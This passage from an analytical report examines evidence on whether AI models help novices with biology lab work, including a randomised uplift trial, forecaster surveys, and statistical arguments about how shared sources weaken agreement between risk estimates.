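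One could fairly reply that experts are supposed to share knowledge. Chemists agree about boiling points largely because they learned them from the same textbooks, and that doesn't make their agreement suspicious. A specialist who refused to read system cards would be more independent but worse informed, and her estimate would probably be less accurate. Sharing also lets experts correct one another, and the overlaps described above are no reason to stop sharing.

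Chemists can rely on the boiling points in their textbooks because many laboratories have measured them and any student can repeat the measurements. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's virus protocol trial without its unpublished rubric. Ten specialists who have read about the trial may give a better estimate than ten who haven't, but their estimates don't count as ten separate trials.

Organisers can let experts share knowledge and still keep track of its sources. They can ask each expert for a first estimate and a list of what they have read, then share all the evidence, ask again, and publish both sets of answers. Righetti's reviewers spent only ten minutes on their flash estimates, so the extra work would be small.

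## A laboratory trial that tested the shared assumptions

Outside estimates and developers' findings both rest on the assumption that an AI model good at biology questions can also help a novice in the laboratory. Active Site ran the largest direct test of this assumption from June to August 2025, giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

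### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the list of available supplies included some useless ones.

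All participants had four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups. Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four of the group's 76 members later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing, so the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

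Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance but later made two changes. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to a small number of successes. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a particular result.

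### What the two groups achieved

The success rates for the separate tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
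| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The cell task came closest. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 63%, which is significant at the usual 5% level. But the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a single significant result is fairly weak evidence.

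People with AI also got further before they failed. They finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of them succeeded than of people without AI. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

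Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the team pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis. It gave a 1.42-fold increase in the chance of success at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the same method gave a 1.32-fold increase (0.69 to 2.35). The team chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

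Only people who had kept their cells alive could go on to produce the virus, so the success rate for the virus already includes success with the cells. Because the tasks were not separate stages in this sense, it would be a mistake to apply the 1.42 to each of three stages and conclude that the overall increase is 2.9-fold.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The team planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did, and two more successes with AI would have put that group ahead. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The trial is therefore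 much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

The trial also bears on Righetti's conditional estimate, which assumes that AI raises laboratory success among science graduates by 10 percentage points. Under Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, the estimated effect in the trial ranges from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7. The trial does not test Righetti's condition directly, because that condition involves influenza virus, a three-month period and people who already have degrees. But the trial's result is a good reason to give q, the probability that AI meets his condition, a low value for the models of mid-2025. An analyst can make that judgement without a developer's test results.

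### Novices working at a computer

A second study from early 2026 had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The range is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

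In this small study, ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and not using it, and 47 people with technical training did the programming and design problems, usually one each. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, compared with 22% for experts. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them, so participants were not getting all the help available.

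The two studies used mostly the same generation of AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models do not explain the gap between their results. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), takes this gap to mean that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Clumsiness at the bench is not enough to explain the contrast, however. In simplified form:

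chance of success in the laboratory = chance of having workable instructions × chance of carrying them out

If AI changes only people's chance of finding workable instructions, their chance of carrying them out correctly cancels out when comparing the groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people with the internet find workable instructions, and 85% of people with AI do. AI then makes success about 1.4 times as likely, whether people carry out the instructions correctly half the time or a tenth of the time. Poor hands-on skill makes successes rare, which makes the ratio hard to measure, but it doesn't by itself shrink the ratio.

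The more likely explanation is how much the internet group could find without AI. Web searches help little on the virology test, so people without AI scored poorly. In the laboratory, people had eight weeks to look for standard methods, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In one computer-based test that fits this explanation, participants received the key scientific paper at the start, and those without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with it.

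AI also gave bad advice in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before joining them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, whereas the rate would be 21% if all 56 were counted as ready to succeed. Hands-on skill was thus a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, though the 29 may also have been the more able participants.

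The computer-based study is closer to developers' evidence than the laboratory trial. SecureBio staff worked on it, and its tasks included the virology test and a second test that major AI firms use, according to its creators in *ABC-Bench* (2026). The study shows that novices using a model can match much of its performance on tests, but not that the tests predict laboratory success.

### What forecasters expected

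Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out. The table compares their median forecasts with the trial team's planning figures and the result.

| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
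| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters also overestimated the group without AI, so too much faith in AI can't explain the whole error. If the median forecaster had known that group's true success rate of 6.6% and kept the same ratio between the groups, the forecast for the AI group would have been about 15%, still nearly three times the actual result. The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, yet they expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which is almost the same as the later pooled estimate for the core tasks. Their main mistake seems to have been expecting novices to find the work much easier than they did.

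The trial does not clearly refute the forecasters' ratio either. The median forecasts imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, which is just inside the pooled range of 0.69 to 2.35. But the forecast success rates for the AI group were plainly too high, since four successes among 77 people are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%.

The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between them was statistically significant. The lowest P value was 0.065, for the gap between virologists and everyone else in forecasts of the AI group's success. The table therefore doesn't prove that superforecasters understand laboratories better than virologists.

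### How the result changed risk estimates

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey after learning the result and seeing one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of estimates narrowed. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

This is a small change for a result that surprised most respondents, but it has reasonable explanations. The outbreak question included laboratory accidents, and the risk of an attack depends on more than novices' skill. Respondents lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. They were also estimating the risk in 2028, when newer AI models would be available. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in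 2026, and 11% in 2030.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their median from 0.18% to 0.10%. They were already less worried than the full group, but only slightly, compared with the range of opinion in the first survey. Predicting the trial accurately did not lead people to one clear view of the wider risk.

### The trial's own ties to developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, funded the trial together with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the ten-member advisory board. Hong and colleagues write that the funders gave advice on the design but had no authority over it. But the board authorised publication after considering the risks. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design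 and operations, without saying what each of them did.

These ties matter because a finding of little uplift could suit companies that want lighter safeguards. But a funder would have found it hard to influence the measurements, because the assessors did not know which group each sample came from and the team published its analysis plan and code. A funder could more plausibly have influenced the trial's design. A shorter trial, for instance, would produce fewer successes and make a real effect easier to miss. There is no sign that anyone chose the length for that reason, and the team's plan assumed that 40% of the AI group would succeed.

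The trial also depended on developers, because it used AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The team chose the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the virology test, and so relied on the assumption it was testing, that these scores indicate how much a model helps novices. This choice made the trial more likely to find an effect if the scores are even a rough guide, but if they are a poor guide, the team may have left out a model that would have helped novices more.

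Some of the people who worked on the outside estimates also worked on the trial. Righetti was one of its two senior authors, and GovAI, which published his bioterrorism model, lists the trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, among its research. Donoughe and Sanders, who worked on both the virology test and the forecasting study, helped with the trial. Jasper Götting, the test's lead author, sat on the three-person committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions for one of the analyses. These people had no obvious reason to favour a result that made their earlier work look less alarming. The trial is valuable as a check because its main result came from measuring laboratory samples rather than from their opinions.

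### Later models and more skilled users

The trial tested novices using AI from mid-2025, and they had GPT-5 only from the fifth week. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot wrong advice and ask better questions. Participants also did the tasks separately, with equipment and materials provided, so success would not show that someone could set up a laboratory and build a virus from start to finish. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

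Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. This could have changed the results of the DNA task. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who needed more help choosing the pieces and method might also have done worse in the lab work.

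Only another trial with people can settle this, and no repeat with 2026 models is known to have been published. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for future trials, which would help cover the cost but keep the industry among the funders.

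## How much agreement between estimates confirms

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey and Righetti's model give fairly similar figures for the risk of an epidemic. Someone who sees both will probably trust each more. How much more trust the agreement justifies depends on whether the figures describe the same event and how much of the evidence behind them is the same.

### Whether the figures measure the same thing

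The table also includes the later survey by Parry and colleagues, in which respondents imagined a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial with newer AI models.

| | Williams and colleagues | Righetti | Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | Outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Causes counted | Any human cause | Attacks by one to five people acting alone | Attacks and accidents |
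| Period | 2028 | Any one year | 2028 |
| Risk without the stated capability | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Stated capability | AI matches the top team on the virology test | AI adds 10 points to graduates' laboratory success and helps them write good attack plans | AI raises novices' success at the trial's core tasks from 5% to 25% |
| Risk with it | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Increase | 5-fold | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |

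The difference in death thresholds matters little. In Righetti's model, 95% of the epidemics that attackers start kill more than 100,000 people, so using the survey's threshold would only lower his estimate from 0.15% to about 0.14%.

The difference in the causes covered matters more. The survey's 0.3% also includes laboratory accidents, states and larger groups, so the event Righetti estimates is nearly a subset of the survey's. If both figures are right, all causes other than lone attackers contribute about 0.16 percentage points. But any figure from Righetti between zero and 0.3% would have been consistent with the survey. The two baselines are therefore compatible, which is weaker confirmation than two teams measuring the same quantity and getting the same answer.

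The conditional figures are harder to compare because one depends on a written test and the other on what people achieve in a laboratory. Righetti judged that the survey's closest match to his 1.0% was a rise from 0.3% to about 2%, which makes his estimate look low. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a median of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. His estimate looks high beside that figure, because he assumed a far smaller effect on laboratory success. Rough agreement is not very surprising when an analyst can choose among several comparisons.

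Righetti also modelled a scenario in which AI helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, and his estimate of the risk rose to 1.3%. He writes in the main text that he checked this result against the survey, but says in the appendix that the survey had no equivalent question.

The three studies agree better on the size of the risk than on how much AI changes it. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected a 20-point gain in novices' success to raise the risk 2.3-fold. Even if half the novices succeeded, their median estimate of the risk was only 1.3%. Righetti assumed a 10-point gain among graduates and got a sevenfold increase. Making influenza virus is harder than the trial's tasks, which explains some of the gap. But a government deciding how to regulate AI would care most about the increase in risk, and the estimates of that increase differ threefold.

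Comparing any of these figures with a developer's findings is even harder, because developers mostly report an uplift ratio, such as Anthropic's 1.97, or a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Righetti found only a few attempts to convert test results into risk estimates. The one developer document he lists is a 2024 post in which OpenAI wrote that it had found it difficult to set a calibrated threshold for risk. Anthropic has mentioned its own probabilistic model but has not published the inputs. If a developer has published a yearly probability of misuse harm, the main outside estimates do not use it for comparison. So when an outside estimate and a system card agree, they usually agree only that AI could make a dangerous task easier.

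### Why overlapping ranges are weak evidence

Righetti's 90% range for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold spread. If another analyst gave a range just as wide in proportion, the two ranges would overlap as long as that analyst's central estimate was between about 0.002% (1 in 42,000) and 12% (1 in 8). The range of an analyst who expects an epidemic every eight years would therefore overlap with Righetti's, though few people would say the two agree.

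Ranges this wide would almost certainly overlap whether both analysts were right or one was wrong by a factor of ten, so the overlap has a weight of about 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Righetti's differences from his reviewers were small compared with the uncertainty within each group, as he notes, but with so much uncertainty, quite large differences would also have looked small.

The closeness of the central estimates is better evidence, since 0.15% and 0.3% differ only twofold and could have differed far more. But a panel's median is itself imprecise. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, respondents' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten. A standard approximation for the uncertainty of a median is

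standard error of the median ≈ 1.25 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of people)

With 77 people this gives 0.24 units, so a similar panel could easily have had a median anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%. The institute's two surveys both had a median of exactly 0.3%, which must be partly luck. Some respondents to the second survey may also have been influenced by the first survey's result, which was published in July 2025, before the second began.

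### When one analyst copies another

Bayes' rule shows how much copying reduces the value of agreement. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each report whether the risk from a new AI model is high or low. Before they report, the probability that the risk is high is 20%. Working alone, each says "high" 80% of the time when the risk is high and 20% of the time when it is low.

Imagine 1,000 models, 200 with high risk and 800 with low risk. Ana rates 160 of the 200 as high risk, and also 160 of the 800. A "high" rating from her therefore raises the chance that a model is high risk from 20% to 160 ÷ 320, or 50%.

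If Ben works independently, he rates 80% of the 160 high-risk models "high" (128) and 20% of the 160 low-risk ones "high" (32). When he and Ana both say "high", the chance that a model is high-risk is therefore 128 ÷ 160, or 80%. If Ben always copies Ana, he rates all 320 "high", and the chance stays at 50%.

Suppose Ben copies Ana half the time and does his own work the other half. Of the 160 high-risk models, he copies "high" for 80 and reaches "high" himself for 64 of the other 80, a total of 144. Of the 160 low-risk models, he copies "high" for 80 and reaches "high" himself for 16 of the other 80, a total of 96. When both say "high", the chance that a model is high-risk is 144 ÷ 240, or 60%.

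| How Ben works | High-risk models that both call "high" | Low-risk models that both call "high" | Chance that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Copies a quarter of the time | 136 | 64 | 68% |
| Copies half the time | 144 | 96 | 60% |
| Always copies | 160 | 160 | 50% |

If c is the share of the time that Ben copies, the weight of his agreement is

weight = (c + (1 − c) × 0.8) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

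The likelihood ratio for his agreement is 4 when he never copies, 1.5 when he copies half the time and 1 when he always copies. His agreement loses value faster than his share of original work falls. When he copies half the time, his agreement raises the chance by 10 percentage points instead of 30, so two-thirds of the gain is lost.

Outside analysts rarely copy each other's conclusions outright, so nobody can look up c for them. But an analyst who takes a central input from the same system card as everyone else is in a similar position to Ben, at least for that input.

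### Whether a follower's opinion counts

Philosophers have studied the same problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the experts on each side. One example is a guru whose followers accept whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, however many followers he has, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. A second person's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Ben meets this condition unless he copies every time.

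In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If they tend to pick gurus with good track records, a large following is some evidence that a guru is reliable, even if none of the followers has examined the claim.

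Jennifer Lackey raised a related objection in 2013. She argued that people who depend on a source can still use their own judgement by checking whether it is trustworthy and watching for reasons to doubt it. Their agreement has weight because they would have withheld it if they had found a problem.

Lackey rightly objects that dependence doesn't make a second opinion worthless, and this applies to outside reviews of system cards. If, to use invented figures, a reviewer endorses 95% of a developer's correct conclusions and 60% of its wrong ones, an endorsement has a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6. It would raise a 50% chance that a conclusion is correct to 61%. That is about as much as Ben adds when he copies half the time, even though all the reviewer's evidence comes from the developer. The weight depends on how often the reviewer would catch a wrong conclusion. A reviewer who sees only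 a published summary will catch fewer wrong conclusions than METR could when it had access to Anthropic's unpublished material, and even a careful reader can't detect an error that leaves no trace in the documents.

*Belief dependence* (2019) offers a more practical test, which is whether one should have expected the experts to reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain in advance, twenty experts provide no more evidence than one. Readers can apply this test by writing down the figure they expect in a second report before opening it. Someone who knew that Righetti's reviewers had read his draft would have expected estimates close to his. The respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had not seen the draft, so the closeness of their baseline to his is stronger evidence.

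### Varied evidence and faulty instruments

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the intuitive claim that two positive results from different instruments support a hypothesis more than two from the same instrument. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) tested it with a probability model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* and found that it can fail. They developed the approach at book length in *Bayesian epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann 2003).

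Suppose, for example, that each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time, whatever the truth. If one instrument is used twice, the chance of two positive results is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if it is false. Together the two results have a weight of 0.232 ÷ 0.032, or 7.25. If two separate instruments are used, each positive result has a weight of 2.25, and together they have a weight of 2.25², or about 5.1. The results from the single instrument have more weight because an unreliable instrument that gave one positive result would probably give a negative one next, so a second positive is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

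*The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) questions the assumption that faulty sources answer at random. If they are systematically biased instead, the thesis holds when full independence is compared with full dependence. In the example, an unreliable instrument would then have a 20% chance of being one that always reads "positive".

| Evidence | Chance that the hypothesis is true |
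|---|---|
| One positive result | 36% |
| Two, from separate instruments | 56% |
| Two, from one instrument that answers at random if faulty | 64% |
| Two, from one instrument that repeats the same answer if faulty | 36% |

A poor benchmark is more like the stuck instrument, because its mismatch with the real task stays the same however often anyone runs it.

*The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* concludes that, even with biased sources, more independence does not always mean stronger support when independence is a matter of degree. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* later finds more cases where the thesis fails and calls it at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". An outside analyst who replaces a good shared test with a poor private one gains independence but may end up with weaker evidence.

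### How many estimates there really are

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They focused mainly on normally distributed errors, because the mathematics is manageable and the result is often a reasonable approximation.

The simplest version assumes that all n estimates are equally precise and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is

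σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of k independent estimates has a variance of σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five estimates with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6 are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent estimates. As the number of estimates, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent estimates, k, approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so no number of estimates with this correlation is worth more than about 1.67 independent ones.

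| Correlation of errors | Two estimates are worth | Five are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Averaging five independent estimates would cut the typical error by 55%, but with ρ = 0.6 the cut is only about 18%. Four such estimates are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones, and adding a fifth raises that only to 1.47. If the fifth were equally precise but unrelated to the other four, the set would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent estimates. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of additional sources can fall very quickly when the sources are dependent. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) aims to give an intuition for this seemingly odd result.

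Counting reports can therefore mislead. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines a different danger, but Righetti has also worked on four related studies. The five publications cover several subjects, so they are not five estimates of one quantity, and his judgement may have influenced all of them.

Climate scientists have the same difficulty because modelling centres have borrowed code and components from one another for decades. Reto Knutti and colleagues showed in 2013 that models with common ancestry tend to produce similar results, so agreement among twenty climate models is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty built independently. Climate scientists can at least compare each model's output with observed temperatures and rainfall, but analysts of AI-enabled epidemics have no comparable record to check their estimates against.

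### Putting limits on the correlation

Nobody has measured ρ among outside estimates of AI misuse risk, or between those estimates and developers' findings. The 0.6 above is only an illustration. Measuring ρ directly would require many forecasts with known outcomes, and large deliberate epidemics are too rare to provide them.

One way to set limits on ρ is to separate each estimate's error into a part that the estimates have in common and a part that they don't:

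ρ = (common error)² ÷ ((common error)² + (separate error)²)

If two runs of the same test have a mismatch of 20 points and a running error of 3, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 400 ÷ 409, or 0.98. Even a hundred runs would then give only as much information about the danger as 1.02 independent measurements. For full risk estimates ρ is probably lower, because different analysts make different assumptions about attackers, laws and disease. An analyst could calculate a lower limit for ρ by counting as shared only the inputs known to come from one source, and an upper limit by also counting every input that might come from one.

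The source of the common error matters as well as its size. Righetti writes that much of the uncertainty in his baseline comes from how many biology PhDs would try to cause an epidemic. His 90% range for that number spans a factor of 100. The survey's respondents also had to make some judgement about it, and they may have relied on the same few historical cases. The errors in the two estimates could then be strongly correlated even if no developer had published a system card.

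Forecasts of related events with known outcomes offer another clue. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for the trial's AI group was 27%, and the result was 5.2%. If the 77 forecasters' errors had been unrelated, they would mostly have cancelled out in the median, so much of this fivefold error must have been common to the group. Suppose individual forecasts typically differed from the median by a factor of three, a figure invented for illustration. On a base-10 log scale, the common error would be 0.72 and the separate error 0.48, which gives ρ of about 0.7.

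That calculation uses a single question, and one surprising result can make the members of any group appear to share an error. Parry and colleagues scored their respondents on 12 questions with known answers, so they could repeat the calculation on more data. But all 12 concern forecasts connected with the trial, and people who misjudge novices in a laboratory may not misjudge terrorists in the same way.

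Analysts could also ask experts to judge the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared several ways of doing this. Asking for a correlation directly gave less variable results than working it out from answers to other questions. Experience and training improved performance somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could help.

Even rough limits on ρ are useful. Someone who knows only that ρ is between 0.3 and 0.9 can still work out that five estimates are worth between 1.1 and 2.3 independent ones.

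### When everyone on a panel has read the same document

The problem also arises within a single panel, where averaging the estimates gives too much weight to information that all the members share. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, model people who have all seen one piece of information and each have some private information.

Suppose nine experts have read a system card that points to a risk of 2%. Each also has private evidence, such as their own laboratory experience, and these nine pieces of evidence point to 0.5% on average. If all ten pieces are equally good, each expert should give the card half the weight, so their estimates average 1.25%. But someone who could see all the evidence would give the card only a tenth of the weight and arrive at (2 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.65%. The experts' average is nearly twice that, even though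 each of them reasoned correctly from the evidence they had. Adding more experts of the same kind would not fix this, because the card would still get half the weight.

Palley and Soll's remedy, which they call pivoting, is to ask each person for their own estimate and for a prediction of the others' average. The experts can't see one another's private evidence, so each expects it to resemble their own best estimate. Their predictions therefore lean further towards the card and average about 1.63%. This is higher than the average estimate of 1.25%, which shows that the common information has pulled the group upwards. Lowering the average estimate by the difference gives about 0.88%, which is closer to 0.65%. Palley tested the idea in three experiments in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* and reports that a simple version can significantly outperform the ordinary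 average.

Evidence from finance suggests that the effect also occurs outside experiments. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the group's consensus became less accurate because it left out useful private information. The data covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings releases, according to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), which also reports that by October 2015 Estimize had stopped showing people others' estimates before they posted their own.

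Reading system cards may likewise make specialists' individual estimates more accurate but their collective estimate less accurate. The loss of collective accuracy may be smaller for risk panels than for earnings forecasters, because earnings forecasters soon learn whether they were right and have more private information about companies than most virologists have about AI-enabled attacks.

A narrower range of estimates is not always a sign of progress. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* describes a 2011 experiment in which people who saw others' predictions moved closer together, but their average did not become more accurate. The forecasters who converged after Active Site's trial had also learned its result, so they had a better reason to change their estimates.

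### What dependent agreement does support

When analysts use the same source, their agreement is good evidence that they have understood it but adds nothing about whether the source is right. Suppose Ana and Ben both base their reports on one system card that correctly indicates high or low risk 80% of the time, and each interprets the card correctly 90% of the time. If the initial chance of high risk is 20%, one report of "high" raises it to 42%, and a second raises it to 49%. More analysts reporting "high" can bring it close to 50% but never above, because 50% is the chance of high risk when the card is known to indicate it.

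Agreement between dependent estimates is evidence that the arithmetic is right if two analysts did the same calculation separately, and that the result doesn't depend much on their choices if they made different ones. Righetti multiplied six inputs, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the total, so the rough match between their baselines is some evidence that breaking the problem into parts did not badly distort the answer. Several of his reviewers overrode the results the model calculated from their inputs, but he found that the model approximated their final judgements well overall.

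Agreement between estimates is not evidence for an input that all the analysts took from the same source, such as a common belief about how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory.

### Why disagreement is informative

Disagreement between dependent analysts can be stronger evidence than their agreement. Ben copies Ana half the time, so his agreement with her loses most of its weight. But if she says "high" and he says "low", he can't have copied her and must have done his own work. Of the 160 high-risk models that Ana calls "high", he works alone on 80 and says "low" for about 16. Of the 160 low-risk models she calls "high", he also works alone on 80 and says "low" for about 64. Only 16 of those 80 "low" answers are for high-risk models, so his disagreement lowers the chance of high risk from 50% to 20%, the same as if he never copied.

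This makes it more significant that the six specialists who read Righetti's draft still estimated a threefold increase in risk, while he estimated a sevenfold one. If each specialist had started from a lower ratio and moved halfway towards his on a logarithmic scale, the original ratio would have been 3² ÷ 7, or about 1.3. Nobody knows how far they moved, and six people are a small group, but the true disagreement is probably larger than the published one.

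The cause of a disagreement is also easier to find when analysts share most of their inputs. Righetti cites two studies of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, that used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions. A reader can trace much of that difference to the input values each chose.

Righetti's reviewers provided similar evidence. One considered raising the share of people who would attempt an attack, as Righetti had done, but decided that this was too speculative. Two others raised the same point, though another expected attempts to increase generally. With the rounded figures in Righetti's table, leaving that share unchanged would lower his conditional estimate from 1.1% to about 0.7%, close to the specialists' median of 0.6%. The match may be a coincidence, since the specialists also differed from him on other inputs, but it suggests that much of the disagreement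 could be about what tempts people to attack, which no developer's test measures.

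## What an independent estimate would require

An outside estimate can be independent in some respects but not others. For example, an analyst might write her own test of an AI model but multiply the result by the same guess about attackers that everyone else uses. Independence is easier to judge when it is split into six conditions, each of which removes a different shared error.

| Condition | Shared error it removes | What it leaves |
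|---|---|---|
| Own access to the model | Mistakes in how the developer ran or reported its tests | A test that may be a poor guide to real attacks |
| Own choice of test | That mismatch, if the new test goes wrong in a different way | Common beliefs about how well any test predicts harm |
| Own baseline data | A common guess about attackers, attempts and damage | The small number of past cases |
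| Experts who answer before seeing developers' material | Anchoring on the same system card | Whatever they had already absorbed |
| Funding the developer can't withdraw | A common reason to soften bad news | Honest mistakes |
| Freedom to publish | A public record without the unwelcome results | Errors in the results themselves |

Some of these conditions are worth more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that two outside estimates each have four sources of error, on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten. Measuring the model contributes 0.2, the test's mismatch with real attacks 0.4, the baseline 0.5 and the team's own choices 0.4. If the two estimates have everything except the teams' own choices in common, the correlation between their errors is

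(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.5²) ÷ (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.45 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.74

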